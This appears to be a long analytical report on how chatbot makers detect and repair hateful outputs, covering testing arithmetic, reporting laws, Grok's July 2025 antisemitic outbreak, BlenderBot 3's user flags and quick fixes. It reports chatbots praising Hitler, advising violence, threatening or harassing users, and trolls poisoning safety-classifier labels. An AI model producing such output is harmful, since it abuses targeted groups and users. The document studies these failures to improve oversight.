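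Reading the replies can cost more than generating them. If a person took one minute over each of 3 million test replies, the job would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Software could screen the replies first, but people would still have to read its false alarms, and it would miss some hateful replies. Attenberg and colleagues show how much checking it takes to find such misses. If one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and a classifier correctly labels 95 percent of both hateful and harmless pages, someone has to check about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it missed.

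A company also has to repeat much of this work for each version, because a clean result for one set of weights and instructions does not guarantee a clean result for the next. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each of which would have needed a new round of tests, and companies can change system prompts far more often. User reports cost a company almost nothing and avoid the delay that thorough testing adds to each release.

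### Legal duties to accept reports and correct faults

Laws also require some companies to accept reports. These laws differ in which reports they cover and whether the company must correct the model afterwards.

China came closest to requiring retraining. Article 15 of its April 2023 draft rules on generative AI, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covered forbidden content that a provider discovered or a user reported. The provider had to filter such content and also prevent it from recurring "through such methods as optimization training within three months". Training was therefore the expected method, but perhaps not the only one.

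The final rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect that August without the deadline. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), lists the deadline among several obligations that the government dropped or softened. Article 14 of the final rules requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop and remove it, make corrections through measures "such as model optimization training", and report to the authorities. Article 15 requires providers to offer an easy way to complain, publish time limits for responding, and tell complainants the outcome.

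The final text has stronger rules on complaints than the draft but a weaker rule on repair, because a provider no longer has to show within a fixed time that the content will not recur. Both versions forbid promoting ethnic hatred and content such as incitement to overturn the socialist system, so a duty to correct the model serves censorship as well as the protection of minorities. Further Chinese rules for human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The draft of those rules included accessible channels for complaints and reports, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*.

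Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services that store users' content to let anyone report a specific item as illegal, and to decide on the report in a timely and diligent way. This process is known as notice and action. It suits a public post on X better than a private chatbot reply, because the article covers information that a user provides, and the company's own model writes the reply. The article also covers only illegal content, which excludes much demeaning text. A platform can comply by deleting the post, even if the chatbot later writes the same thing again.

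Larger services have wider duties under the DSA. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function and submit to independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the risk assessment could extend to the chat function as a "related system", but this is unsettled. Fines can reach 6 percent of global revenue, and Grok already faces an investigation under the same law, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

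Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or policing, to report serious incidents to the authorities. Ordinary chatbots are not usually in that category. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amended the Act so that the rules for the main list of high-risk uses apply only from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 55 is more relevant to large chatbots because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to record serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office. A serious incident can include a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the duty might cover a severe outbreak of hateful posts but is unlikely to cover a single slur.

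California's frontier AI law, the main American example, does even less for users. Signed in September 2025, it requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. It defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so hateful text does not count.

Of these rules, only China's expressly include training as a way to correct a model that has produced illegal content. Elsewhere, a company's promise to update its model after users report a failure is mostly voluntary.

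### What xAI's tests should have caught

xAI needed users to discover that Grok was praising Hitler, and neither the rarity of such output nor the law explains why. On July 21, 2025, a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two House members wrote to Musk about the posts. In the letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office published, they said Grok had repeated a single antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour.

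If Grok was writing a million replies an hour at the time, a deliberately high guess, one hundred cases in an hour would mean a rate of one in 10,000, and a test of 30,000 typical posts would very probably have found the trope. At 100,000 replies an hour, 3,000 posts would have been enough. These estimates are too optimistic if users copied each other's provocations after the first posts spread, because an earlier test would not have included the copies. But xAI did not have to rely on a random sample. Testers can ask about antisemitism directly and give the chatbot hostile threads to answer, and both make a failure far more likely than in average traffic.

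The legislators asked whether any of xAI's tests before an update measured the risk of promoting antisemitism or violence against Jews. They also asked about May 2025, when Grok expressed doubt that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. Even a very short test of antisemitic output should include a question about the number of victims. xAI blamed the reply on an "unauthorized modification". If so, the change bypassed review, and better test questions would not have helped. xAI needed a rule against changing Grok's instructions without running the tests.

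The same may be true of July. The letter refers to an update that Musk announced on July 4, but xAI blamed a change that went live only 16 hours before the company switched Grok off. If xAI is right, testing the July 4 version would have missed the fault, and to catch it the company would have had to test every later change to the instructions too.

Other failures from the same month were much harder to foresee. Few testers would have guessed that asking Grok for its surname would lead it to the "MechaHitler" meme. It is reasonable for a company to rely on users to find that sort of failure, but much less reasonable to rely on them to find praise of Hitler, which had been the best-known example of a chatbot scandal since Tay.

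### Who bears the cost

Attenberg and colleagues paid their testers, who knew they were looking for hateful material, whereas chatbot users who report slurs are unpaid and did not agree to look for them. The person a slur targets may not even use the chatbot, particularly if the reply is public. Critics therefore object that companies save money by using the public as unpaid testers and leave the targets of abuse to bear much of the harm.

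Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, partly support this objection. They argue that designers must consider harm to third parties, and that documents written before release are not enough for a system that its makers keep updating from feedback. A change that helps most users can undo earlier protection for a vulnerable group. They propose a public document that the developer updates along with the system, recording what each change was meant to achieve and what evidence would show that it had failed. This would at least let the people who reported a fault see what the company did about it, though it would not pay anyone for being abused.

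Companies and their researchers reply that no private test can replace public use. In his apology for Tay, Peter Lee of Microsoft argued that developing AI well requires trying it out with many people, often in public, though he added that this should be done without offending them. Dinan and colleagues, several of whom worked at Facebook, define safety partly as the ability of users and developers to anticipate new threats together, rather than as the absence of risk. The arithmetic supports this reply for failures as rare as one in many millions, but not for failures that a few thousand well-chosen tests would find, where the objection is strongest.

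A company can also limit the damage while it learns from users, for instance by releasing an update to a small share of them first. Suppose a failure affects one reply in 10,000, the chatbot writes 50 million replies a day, and the company needs 16 hours after the first report to fix the failure. With a full release, the chatbot would write about 3,300 more harmful replies in that time. If only 1 percent of traffic went to the new version, it would write about 33.

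A gradual release does not, however, reduce the harm done before the first report. If readers report one harmful reply in a hundred, the chatbot writes 100 of them on average before the company hears of the problem, whether that takes half an hour or two days. To lower that number, the company has to get more readers to report harmful replies or check a sample of live replies itself.

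## What user flags catch and what they miss

Companies rarely publish how many harmful replies their users report, let alone how many go unreported. Meta published enough data to estimate both for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to American adults in August 2022. The model is long out of date, but the data are still worth studying because Meta's researchers compared users' flags with paid raters' judgments, and few public sources allow that comparison.

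### What BlenderBot 3's users reported

Users of *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) could rate any of the chatbot's messages thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could choose a reason from a short menu, which included "rude / inappropriate". The chatbot also had an output filter that replaced unsafe replies with a canned change of subject, so users saw only the bad replies that the filter missed.

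Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks, with about 2.76 million messages from the chatbot. About 31 percent of users gave some feedback, but users rated fewer than one message in twenty and marked about one in a thousand as inappropriate. Meta later trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on these data.

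The researchers also had three paid raters judge each message in a sample and took the majority verdict. The raters found 1.1 percent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate, a category that includes ordinary rudeness. The rate was 0.6 percent in standard conversations and 2.4 percent in adversarial ones, which Xu and colleagues defined as those where the chatbot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of the messages.

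### Recall and precision of the "inappropriate" button

If 1.1 percent of the 2.76 million messages were inappropriate, there were about 30,400 inappropriate messages. Users flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate. Raters checked all of these and called 45.8 percent good, which leaves about 1,230 bad ones. Some of those may have been bad for other reasons, such as being off topic, so users caught at most about 4 percent of the inappropriate messages (recall), and at most 54 percent of their flags were correct (precision).

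This estimate is rough. The 1.1 percent seems to come from just over 6,000 rated messages, of which only about 70 were inappropriate. Sampling error alone could put the true total between 23,000 and 38,000, and recall between 3 and 5 percent. The paper's percentage of "inappropriate" flags also implies about 2,780 of them instead of 2,272, which would raise recall to 5 percent.

Some users may have flagged offensive replies under a reason other than "inappropriate." They gave about 53,500 thumbs-downs for other reasons. If one in twenty of those was for an inappropriate reply, users flagged about 13 percent of such replies in total, but a company that looked only at the "inappropriate" flags would still have seen 4 percent.

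A flag that raters dispute may still be correct. In an earlier check on a smaller version of the chatbot, Shuster and colleagues counted a message as bad if any one of three raters disliked it, and by that rule the raters agreed with 79 percent of users' thumbs-downs. In the later check, which required a majority, they agreed with only about half. The two checks covered different versions, but the stricter rule probably explains much of the drop. A majority can also be wrong. On an exchange like the "lynching tree" conversation, a panel of three could easily outvote the one person who understood the insult.

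Despite their faults, the flags were an efficient way to find bad replies. An employee could have read all 2,272 at about 22 a day and found up to 1,230 inappropriate messages. Finding as many at random would have meant reading about 112,000 messages.

The flags were much worse for measuring the problem. Judging by the flags, one message in a thousand was inappropriate, about a tenth of the raters' figure, and adversarial conversations looked hardly any worse than the rest. The table uses the higher count of flags because the paper splits only that count between the two groups.

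| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot messages | 1.96 million | 0.80 million |
| Inappropriate, according to raters | 0.59% (about 11,600) | 2.4% (about 19,200) |
| Marked inappropriate by users | 0.099% (about 1,940) | 0.104% (about 830) |
| Share of those flags that raters called bad | 56% | 50% |
| Highest possible recall | About 9% | About 2% |

More than 60 percent of the inappropriate messages came from adversarial conversations, where users were least likely to report them. A company that tracked only the flag rate would have concluded the two groups were equally safe.

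### Who flags and who does not

The most likely reason for the difference is that people who provoke a chatbot into abuse often enjoy the result, and some praise it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two public collections of conversations for messages in which users reacted to the previous answer. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than prompts chosen at random. In some of the examples they read, users thanked models for not refusing improper requests, sometimes to encourage them to go further. A company that treats praise as a sign of a good answer could therefore reward abuse, much as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped to make GPT-4o more flattering to users.

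Users who complain mostly want the product to work better. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had used its feedback buttons. Among the 152 who had written comments, raising a social or ethical concern was the least common main reason for doing so. Daily users were more likely to use the thumbs buttons, and people who had used other AI tools were more likely to write comments. The sample was young, mostly male and not representative, so these results are better evidence of what kind of person gives feedback than of how common feedback is.

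Some people don't know they can report a reply. Among the 78 respondents who had not used the buttons, the most common reason was that they had not noticed them. Others may doubt that reporting helps. Some participants in *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of why people flag posts on social media, believed flagging rarely gets anything removed. ChatGPT's users had little reason to think otherwise, since only 11 percent of those who wrote comments said they had heard back from OpenAI.

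The design of feedback tools can discourage reports of hateful or abusive output. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (October 2026) inspected 40 products with generative AI features for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study carried out with the online marketplace eBay. Eight had no way to give feedback on those features. In the other 32, the menus always offered reasons such as inaccuracy or irrelevance, but only some offered harm, bias or offensive content, and a few of those put these options in a submenu. Some products had a separate "Report" option elsewhere. Few let users comment on a whole chat, which is a problem when a conversation turns abusive gradually and no single reply looks very bad.

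Frik and colleagues also tested a prototype with 13 eBay users. Participants readily used the thumbs for an unhelpful answer. For a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some ignored the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it, because they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. Adding a flag icon confused some people, who could not tell how it differed from a thumbs-down. We can't tell from 13 users of one marketplace how common this confusion is, but the finding suggests one way BlenderBot 3's users could have been offended without pressing the right button.

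The people a reply demeans often cannot report it. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that only someone already in the conversation can use ChatGPT's feedback buttons. In a private chat, that person may be the one who asked for the slur. When a reply is public, bystanders can report it too. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes bystanders who reported abuse of somebody else without that person's knowledge, and Grok's replies on X had bystanders of this kind.

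### False and hostile reports

Some people also misuse reporting systems. The Twitter study describes users who falsely reported accounts for harassment, and others who filled the reporting form with threats against the reviewers. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses the term "poison reports" for false reports meant to damage the platform itself by making true reports harder for the operator to recognise. For example, a group could do this to a chatbot by marking accurate answers about the Holocaust as hateful or coded slurs as good.

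How reliable user flags are depends on the service. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that most abuse reports on the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers were valid, even though the site did not penalise false ones. Raters agreed with "inappropriate" flags only slightly less often in BlenderBot 3's adversarial conversations than in its standard ones. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that even hostile users often give honest feedback.

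Still, a company that trains a filter or a reward model on flags needs some protection against liars. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested methods based on the idea that trolls tend to be repeat offenders. The best method has four steps:

1. Divide the messages that users have labelled safe or unsafe into several parts, and train a classifier on all but one of them.
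2. Use the classifier to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every message has a prediction.
3. Discard everything from users whose labels disagree with the predictions more often than a set limit.
4. Discard the other users' individual labels that disagree, and train the final classifier on what is left.

In the main experiment, half the simulated users were trolls who reversed 80 percent of their labels. The classifier made errors on 4 percent of test messages with only honest users and 31 percent with the trolls included. The four-step method reduced the error rate to 12 percent, while perfectly removing all the trolls' data would have reduced it to 8 percent. Judging each label separately, without considering who supplied it, gave 19 percent. Discarding whole users without the fourth step gave 23 percent, because it also threw out the good labels that part-time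 trolls supply.

A less strict version gives each label a trust score, αf + (1 − α)g. Here f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the weight on the single label. Discarding labels with low scores reduced the error to 15 percent.

These methods fail against a more careful attack. Ju and colleagues simulated "gaslight trolls", who submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all safe. The error rate with ordinary training was 21 percent. None of the methods did better, and the four-step method raised it to 28 percent. The training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the classifier had little basis for rejecting the trolls' labels. Coded antisemitism that a group of users consistently approves would be a similar case.

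The experiment was also small, with about 200 training messages from roughly 20 simulated users. On BlenderBot 3's real flags, discarding unreliable users helped only slightly. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on about 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and removing those users raised its accuracy from 80.7 to 82.0 percent. Training on about 23,000 paid ratings instead gave 88.8 percent. The test favoured the paid ratings, because paid raters also supplied its correct answers, but the result suggests that hostile users were not the main weakness of the flags.

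Filtering by user can also exclude people who recognise coded insults that most people miss, a group none of the simulated users represented. These people will keep disagreeing with a classifier trained on most people's labels, so a filter based on that disagreement cannot distinguish them from trolls. The company may then discard valuable reports that few other users would make.

### Complaints made in the conversation

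Many dissatisfied users ignore the buttons and tell the chatbot what it did wrong. When Liu and colleagues labelled 109 conversations by hand, more than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. A company that could collect these remarks would have far more reports to work with, but they are hard to find. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini found only 36 percent of them in whole conversations, with a precision of 61 percent.

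Researchers disagree about how useful these remarks are. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised, once using the criticism and once using only the original question. On one of their two datasets, a reward model given the question but not the criticism scored the version written with the criticism higher just 19 percent of the time. When the reward model was also given the criticism, the figure was 48 percent, still no better than even.

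Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that such results reflect bad judging. They had two models revise answers from real conversations. Without the user's complaint, the larger model fixed the problem in 70 percent of cases and the smaller one in 26 percent. With the complaint, the rates rose to 89 and 53 percent. In experiments with planted errors, even telling a model only that something was wrong helped a little.

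They then asked another model to choose the better revision in cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the problem. On real conversations, it chose the corrected answer 34 percent of the time for the larger model's revisions and 54 percent for the smaller one's. It often chose a revision with stylistic changes over the corrected one.

None of this work covered hateful text. The result on real conversations also depends on an automated check of whether a problem had been fixed, which agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). On the planted errors, where agreement was strong, the judge still chose the corrected answer only 55 percent of the time for the larger model. If hateful replies behave similarly, a user's complaint will sometimes reveal a fault that a company's own models would miss even when given the reply.

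### Other ways a company hears of a failure

Flags are one of several sources, and their biases differ enough that a company gains from using more than one.

| Source | What it covers | Speed | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| User flags | Replies, public or private, that a user dislikes enough to report | Immediate to send; sorting takes longer | Towards frequent users and complaints about usefulness |
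| Public posts and journalism | Mostly public replies, and private ones that users share | Hours, once a case spreads | Towards shocking replies and famous chatbots |
| Formal flaw reports and bounties | Faults that a researcher can document | Slow, since someone must write and review each report | Towards security faults and expert reporters |
| Automated monitoring | Potentially every reply | Seconds | Towards the kinds of abuse in its training data |

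Public complaints can reveal problems that a product's controls have failed to stop. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot, from Google's app store. Among 35,105 negative reviews, they identified 800 that described unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot. In 177 of these, users said the behaviour persisted, often after they had objected. In 85, users described safety measures that had failed, such as relationship settings that the chatbot ignored. The 800 reviews show that the problem was recurrent, but not how common it was, because most users do not write reviews.

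Much of what people post, like much of what they flag, is about quality. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorted Reddit complaints about seven chatbots into seven categories of risk, and the category for whether answers are valid and reliable had 18,863 mentions. Hateful replies get attention mainly when they are extreme or public, as Grok's were, and the company then has a strong reason to act within hours. However, a screenshot may leave out the prompt, as happened with Tay, while a flag made inside the product can include the whole conversation.

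Formal reports contain more detail than user flags. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes adapting a long-standing practice in computer security, in which people who find a weakness tell the company and give it time to respond before going public. The proposal covers any unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope, so a hateful reply would qualify even if nobody had breached the system's security. It is less clear what would count as a flaw in a chatbot whose maker intends it to be provocative.

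Formal channels are hard to use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. It found that many AI researchers did not know the systems existed. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but most asked only for the model's name, not its version or how the reporter had accessed it. Without those details, staff may be unable to reproduce a fault that depends on one product's system prompt. The paper also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same fault. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a common form with six required fields that can send one report to several organisations, but they have not yet measured whether it increases reporting.

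Bounty programs, which pay for reports, often exclude hateful or abusive output. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* does not cover jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language, although OpenAI may consider other flaws that lead directly to harm. A researcher who gets a chatbot to produce slurs may therefore have no better way to report them than the thumbs-down button.

Automated monitoring is the only one of these sources that can cover every reply, including those that users enjoyed, but it can depend heavily on the others, as BlenderBot 3 shows. On labelled data from the public service, the original safety filter scored 51 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. After Xu and colleagues retrained it with labelled messages from the same service, it scored 98. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because any unsafe reply that reached users had already got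 past the original filter, and the retrained filter was tested on data much like its new training examples. On an older set of deliberately difficult messages, the retrained filter scored 79, compared with 86 for the original. It had learned to recognise the abuse that BlenderBot 3's users encountered in 2022, but might not recognise what people tried next.

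## Repairs that leave the model unchanged: instructions, filters and shutdowns

When users report that a chatbot is abusing people in public, its maker needs a repair that works within hours, which rules out retraining. Staff can delete the replies, switch the chatbot off, edit its instructions, shorten its conversations or filter what it writes, without changing the model's weights. xAI used most of these repairs on Grok in one week of July 2025.

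### Grok's failure of July 7–12, 2025

In June, Musk complained that Grok repeated the views of the mainstream press. On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly", and two days later xAI published a rewritten system prompt on GitHub. xAI had added instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated (Saeedy, 2025, *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*) and to assume that subjective views from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*).

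At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI also changed some of the software that prepares Grok's input on X. It did not disclose the change until the following Saturday.

On July 8, Grok named Hitler as the right person to deal with supposed hatred of white people, made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames, and called itself "MechaHitler". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Grok also advised users on how to break into a Minnesota attorney's home and rape him. The attorney told Saeedy that there were hundreds of posts like this.

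xAI's staff noticed the problem that morning, and the company gives 3:13 p.m. as the time it disabled Grok on X. To users the shutdown looked more gradual. Grok first stopped writing text and answered only with images, and later stopped posting those too. People could still talk to it in a private tab, according to Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*.

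By about 4 p.m., based on the times in Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), xAI had used the Grok account to post its statement crediting "the millions of users on X". There the company promised to remove the posts, mentioned its new ban on hate speech, and spoke of updating the model "where training could be improved". That night it deleted the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt.

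On July 9, a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok for insulting the country's president, and Poland's digital minister said he would report the chatbot to the European Commission, according to Click2Houston's *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025). xAI released Grok 4 late that day, as it had planned before the scandal.

xAI apologised on July 12, published its explanation and switched the public bot back on. It again thanked X's users, this time for feedback that had helped to "identify the abuse" of Grok, as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts*. But it now blamed the software change of July 7 and old instructions that the change had brought back.

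### Deleting posts and switching the chatbot off

Staff can delete an offending post in seconds once they find it, but deleting it doesn't prevent the next one. After xAI removed some of Grok's posts, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in several more, according to Information Age's *xAI's Grok bot goes on anti-Semitic tirade*. Other offending posts were still accessible after the company announced the clean-up, according to The Decoder's *Grok praised Hitler and spread anti-Semitic memes following a recent update*.

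Because copies survive deletion, text that a chatbot publishes can also become input for its successor, as when Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" meme.

Before deleting a post, a company should save the whole thread and everything else the model received, or staff may be unable to reproduce the fault. Even a screenshot that shows the prompt may mislead outsiders, because a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *No, Grok, No*.

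Switching the chatbot off is the surest way to stop harmful replies, and staff can do it before they know the cause. The main weakness is that a company may act late. If xAI noticed the posts before noon, at least three hours passed before it disabled Grok. At the hourly rate cited in the legislators' letter to Musk, Grok could have repeated a single antisemitic trope another 300 times in those three hours. A company may hesitate because a shutdown also stops every harmless reply, and many people on X use Grok to check facts and follow the news.

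A partial shutdown disrupts less of the service, but the operator needs some idea of where the fault is. xAI kept the private version running, which was reasonable if only the public bot had received the bad instructions. If the fault had been in weights that both versions shared, users could have received the same abuse in private.

### Finding and removing a bad instruction

Editing the system prompt lets a company keep the chatbot running, but the company first has to find the right line.

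xAI's statement of July 12, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces almost in full, describes how it looked for the cause. The software change of July 7 had added 11 old instructions to Grok's input. Engineers then ran ablation tests, in which they remove part of a system, repeat the same inputs and see whether the fault goes away.

With 11 instructions, removing each one in turn takes 11 rounds. This can miss a cause if two instructions are each enough to produce the fault, because removing either one leaves the other in place. Removing every pair takes another 55 rounds, and trying every combination takes 2^11, or 2,048. A model's output also varies at random, so each round needs many replies. Engineers need about 430 replies with the instruction and 430 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in abusive replies from 10 to 5 percent, at the usual 5 percent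 significance level. Software can generate and score that many quickly. xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments", but did not publish the number or the results.

Based on the tests, xAI blamed three lines in Grok's instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI said that together they made Grok put engagement ahead of its "core values" and reinforce any hate speech already in the thread, which is the danger of tone-matching instructions described earlier.

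The added instructions also called Grok "maximally based", internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions. xAI did not blame that line. The tests may have ruled it out as a cause, but nobody outside the company can tell without the results.

On the night of July 8, xAI deleted a line from Grok's published prompt, but that line was not among the three it later blamed. So by xAI's own account, this public edit did not remove the main cause. If xAI had switched Grok back on that night with no other change, the abuse could well have resumed.

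The later repair was more thorough. xAI deleted the whole set of added instructions, removed the old code, and simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the abuse to confirm that the problem was gone. It also said it had added monitoring and new pre-release checks.

Adding an instruction is less reliable than removing a bad one. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. Willison found in the published changes that xAI had responded by adding a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". But the rest of the input and what the model learned in training also affect its answers. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. Mowshowitz quotes an AI researcher, known online as Roon, who thinks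 it is hard to change a model's deeply ingrained habits, such as its writing style or general outlook, with a prompt.

A prompt edit is also easy to undo. xAI had removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's instructions, but Grok 4's instructions included it, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

### Whether the instructions or the model were at fault

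xAI's explanations changed during the week. On July 8 it spoke of improving training. On July 12 it said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The same day, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as quoted by the technology site Maginative (2025). He expected xAI's next foundation model, its term for what is here called a base model, to be much better.

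The last two explanations are compatible, because an instruction can trigger behaviour that the weights make possible. Musk was also discussing a wider problem than the 16-hour failure, since he wanted a model that avoided both left-wing answers and "mechahitler". PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports that he had separately blamed the failure itself on "a system prompt regression". The early talk of training is harder to reconcile with the rest, because none of the repairs xAI listed on July 12 changed the weights.

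There is good evidence that instructions caused the sudden outbreak. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected, and users' reports at the time, summarised by Mowshowitz, also suggested that only the public Grok had gone wrong. If the private version had the same weights, the weights alone could not have caused the failure.

On July 5, Grok wrote that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios, Axios reported. The old instructions that xAI blamed were not restored until July 7, so they cannot explain this reply, which also came a day before the company published its rewritten prompt. The reply was milder than those of July 8, which the old instructions may have made much worse.

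Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the line about politically incorrect claims would not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model. He wrote this before xAI disclosed the other instructions, and reported no test. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, told Click2Houston that a fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids". Ringer thought that xAI had quietly begun using Grok 4 on X, which the company did not mention in its later statement.

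The old instructions most likely set off the outbreak in a model that was already too prone to go along with antisemitism. Researchers could test this by giving the same 11 instructions and hostile threads to several companies' models. If the others mostly refused to join in, Grok's training would deserve more of the blame.

### What outsiders could check

xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts after a failure in May, and this gave outsiders some useful evidence. GitHub's logs confirmed when the company added and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. They also lent some support to its claim that the instructions added on July 7 were old. One of them told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority, and xAI had published the same wording on May 16.

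However, Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about not being afraid to offend people was missing from the published history. xAI updated the public files by hand, so they could differ from what Grok was using. Willison recommended updating them automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Automatic updates might still have missed the July fault, because the extra instructions came from code elsewhere in the system.

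Nobody outside xAI could inspect that code, count the harmful replies or repeat the ablation tests on the same system. The company's criteria for good and bad answers were not public either, according to Saeedy. xAI also did not specify how it was blocking hate speech.

Users could not reliably find out what had happened by asking Grok. On July 8 it generated text attributing its posts to "an earlier model iteration" and their deletion to people higher up at xAI. A language model has no special access to such facts and can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. xAI also posted its official statements from Grok's account, so readers had to guess which posts came from the company and which from the model.

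### Limiting the length of conversations

Microsoft tried a different quick repair in February 2023, soon after it opened its Bing chatbot to testers. In long conversations, Bing insulted and threatened some users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him. On February 17, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a question and an answer each) and each user to 50 turns a day, because it said very long conversations could confuse the model. Earlier that week, it had said that problems tended to arise after 15 or more questions and that Bing sometimes took on the user's tone.

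The limit on conversation length works because a chatbot bases each reply on its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages. Suppose a conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning hostile at every turn, and then stays hostile until it ends. If 10,000 people each have one conversation of 50 turns, the chatbot will write about 1,270 hostile replies. If they each have ten conversations of five turns instead, it will write about 150. The total number of turns is the same, but each new conversation starts without the earlier hostile text. The benefit would be greater if the risk rises as a conversation gets longer, as Microsoft's account suggests.

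An operator can introduce a limit like this in minutes, without having to define hateful text. But it doesn't prevent a harmful first reply, and it would have done little against Grok's failure on X, where a single request could include a whole hostile thread. It also interrupts people who have a good reason to talk for longer. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns within days and increased it further over the following months. A five-turn limit would make many products useless today, because people use chatbots for tasks that take hours.

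### Updating a filter from a few reported cases

Lowering an output filter's cut-off is quick, but it blocks more harmless replies and may still miss a kind of abuse the filter does not recognise. In July 2025, Grok kept using the phrase "every damn time", which antisemites use to comment on a Jewish surname. A filter that blocked the phrase would also block it in a complaint about late trains. A filter given only the reply, without the post it answered, might not flag it.

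To teach a classifier about such a case, a company can proceed as follows:

1. Staff confirm that the reported replies are harmful and save them with the conversation around them.
2. They search live traffic for similar cases and have people label them.
3. A language model writes further variants, and staff add harmless texts that look similar, such as the complaint about trains.
4. Engineers train the classifier further on this material.
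5. They set a new cut-off using ordinary conversations, so that false alarms do not rise much, and test the filter on cases they left out of the training.

Harmful content is hard to find in live traffic because most of the traffic is harmless. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI searched for it for an early moderation system. In a sample of users' prompts, only 0.017 percent contained hateful content involving threats, so finding 100 examples at random would have meant reading about 590,000 prompts.

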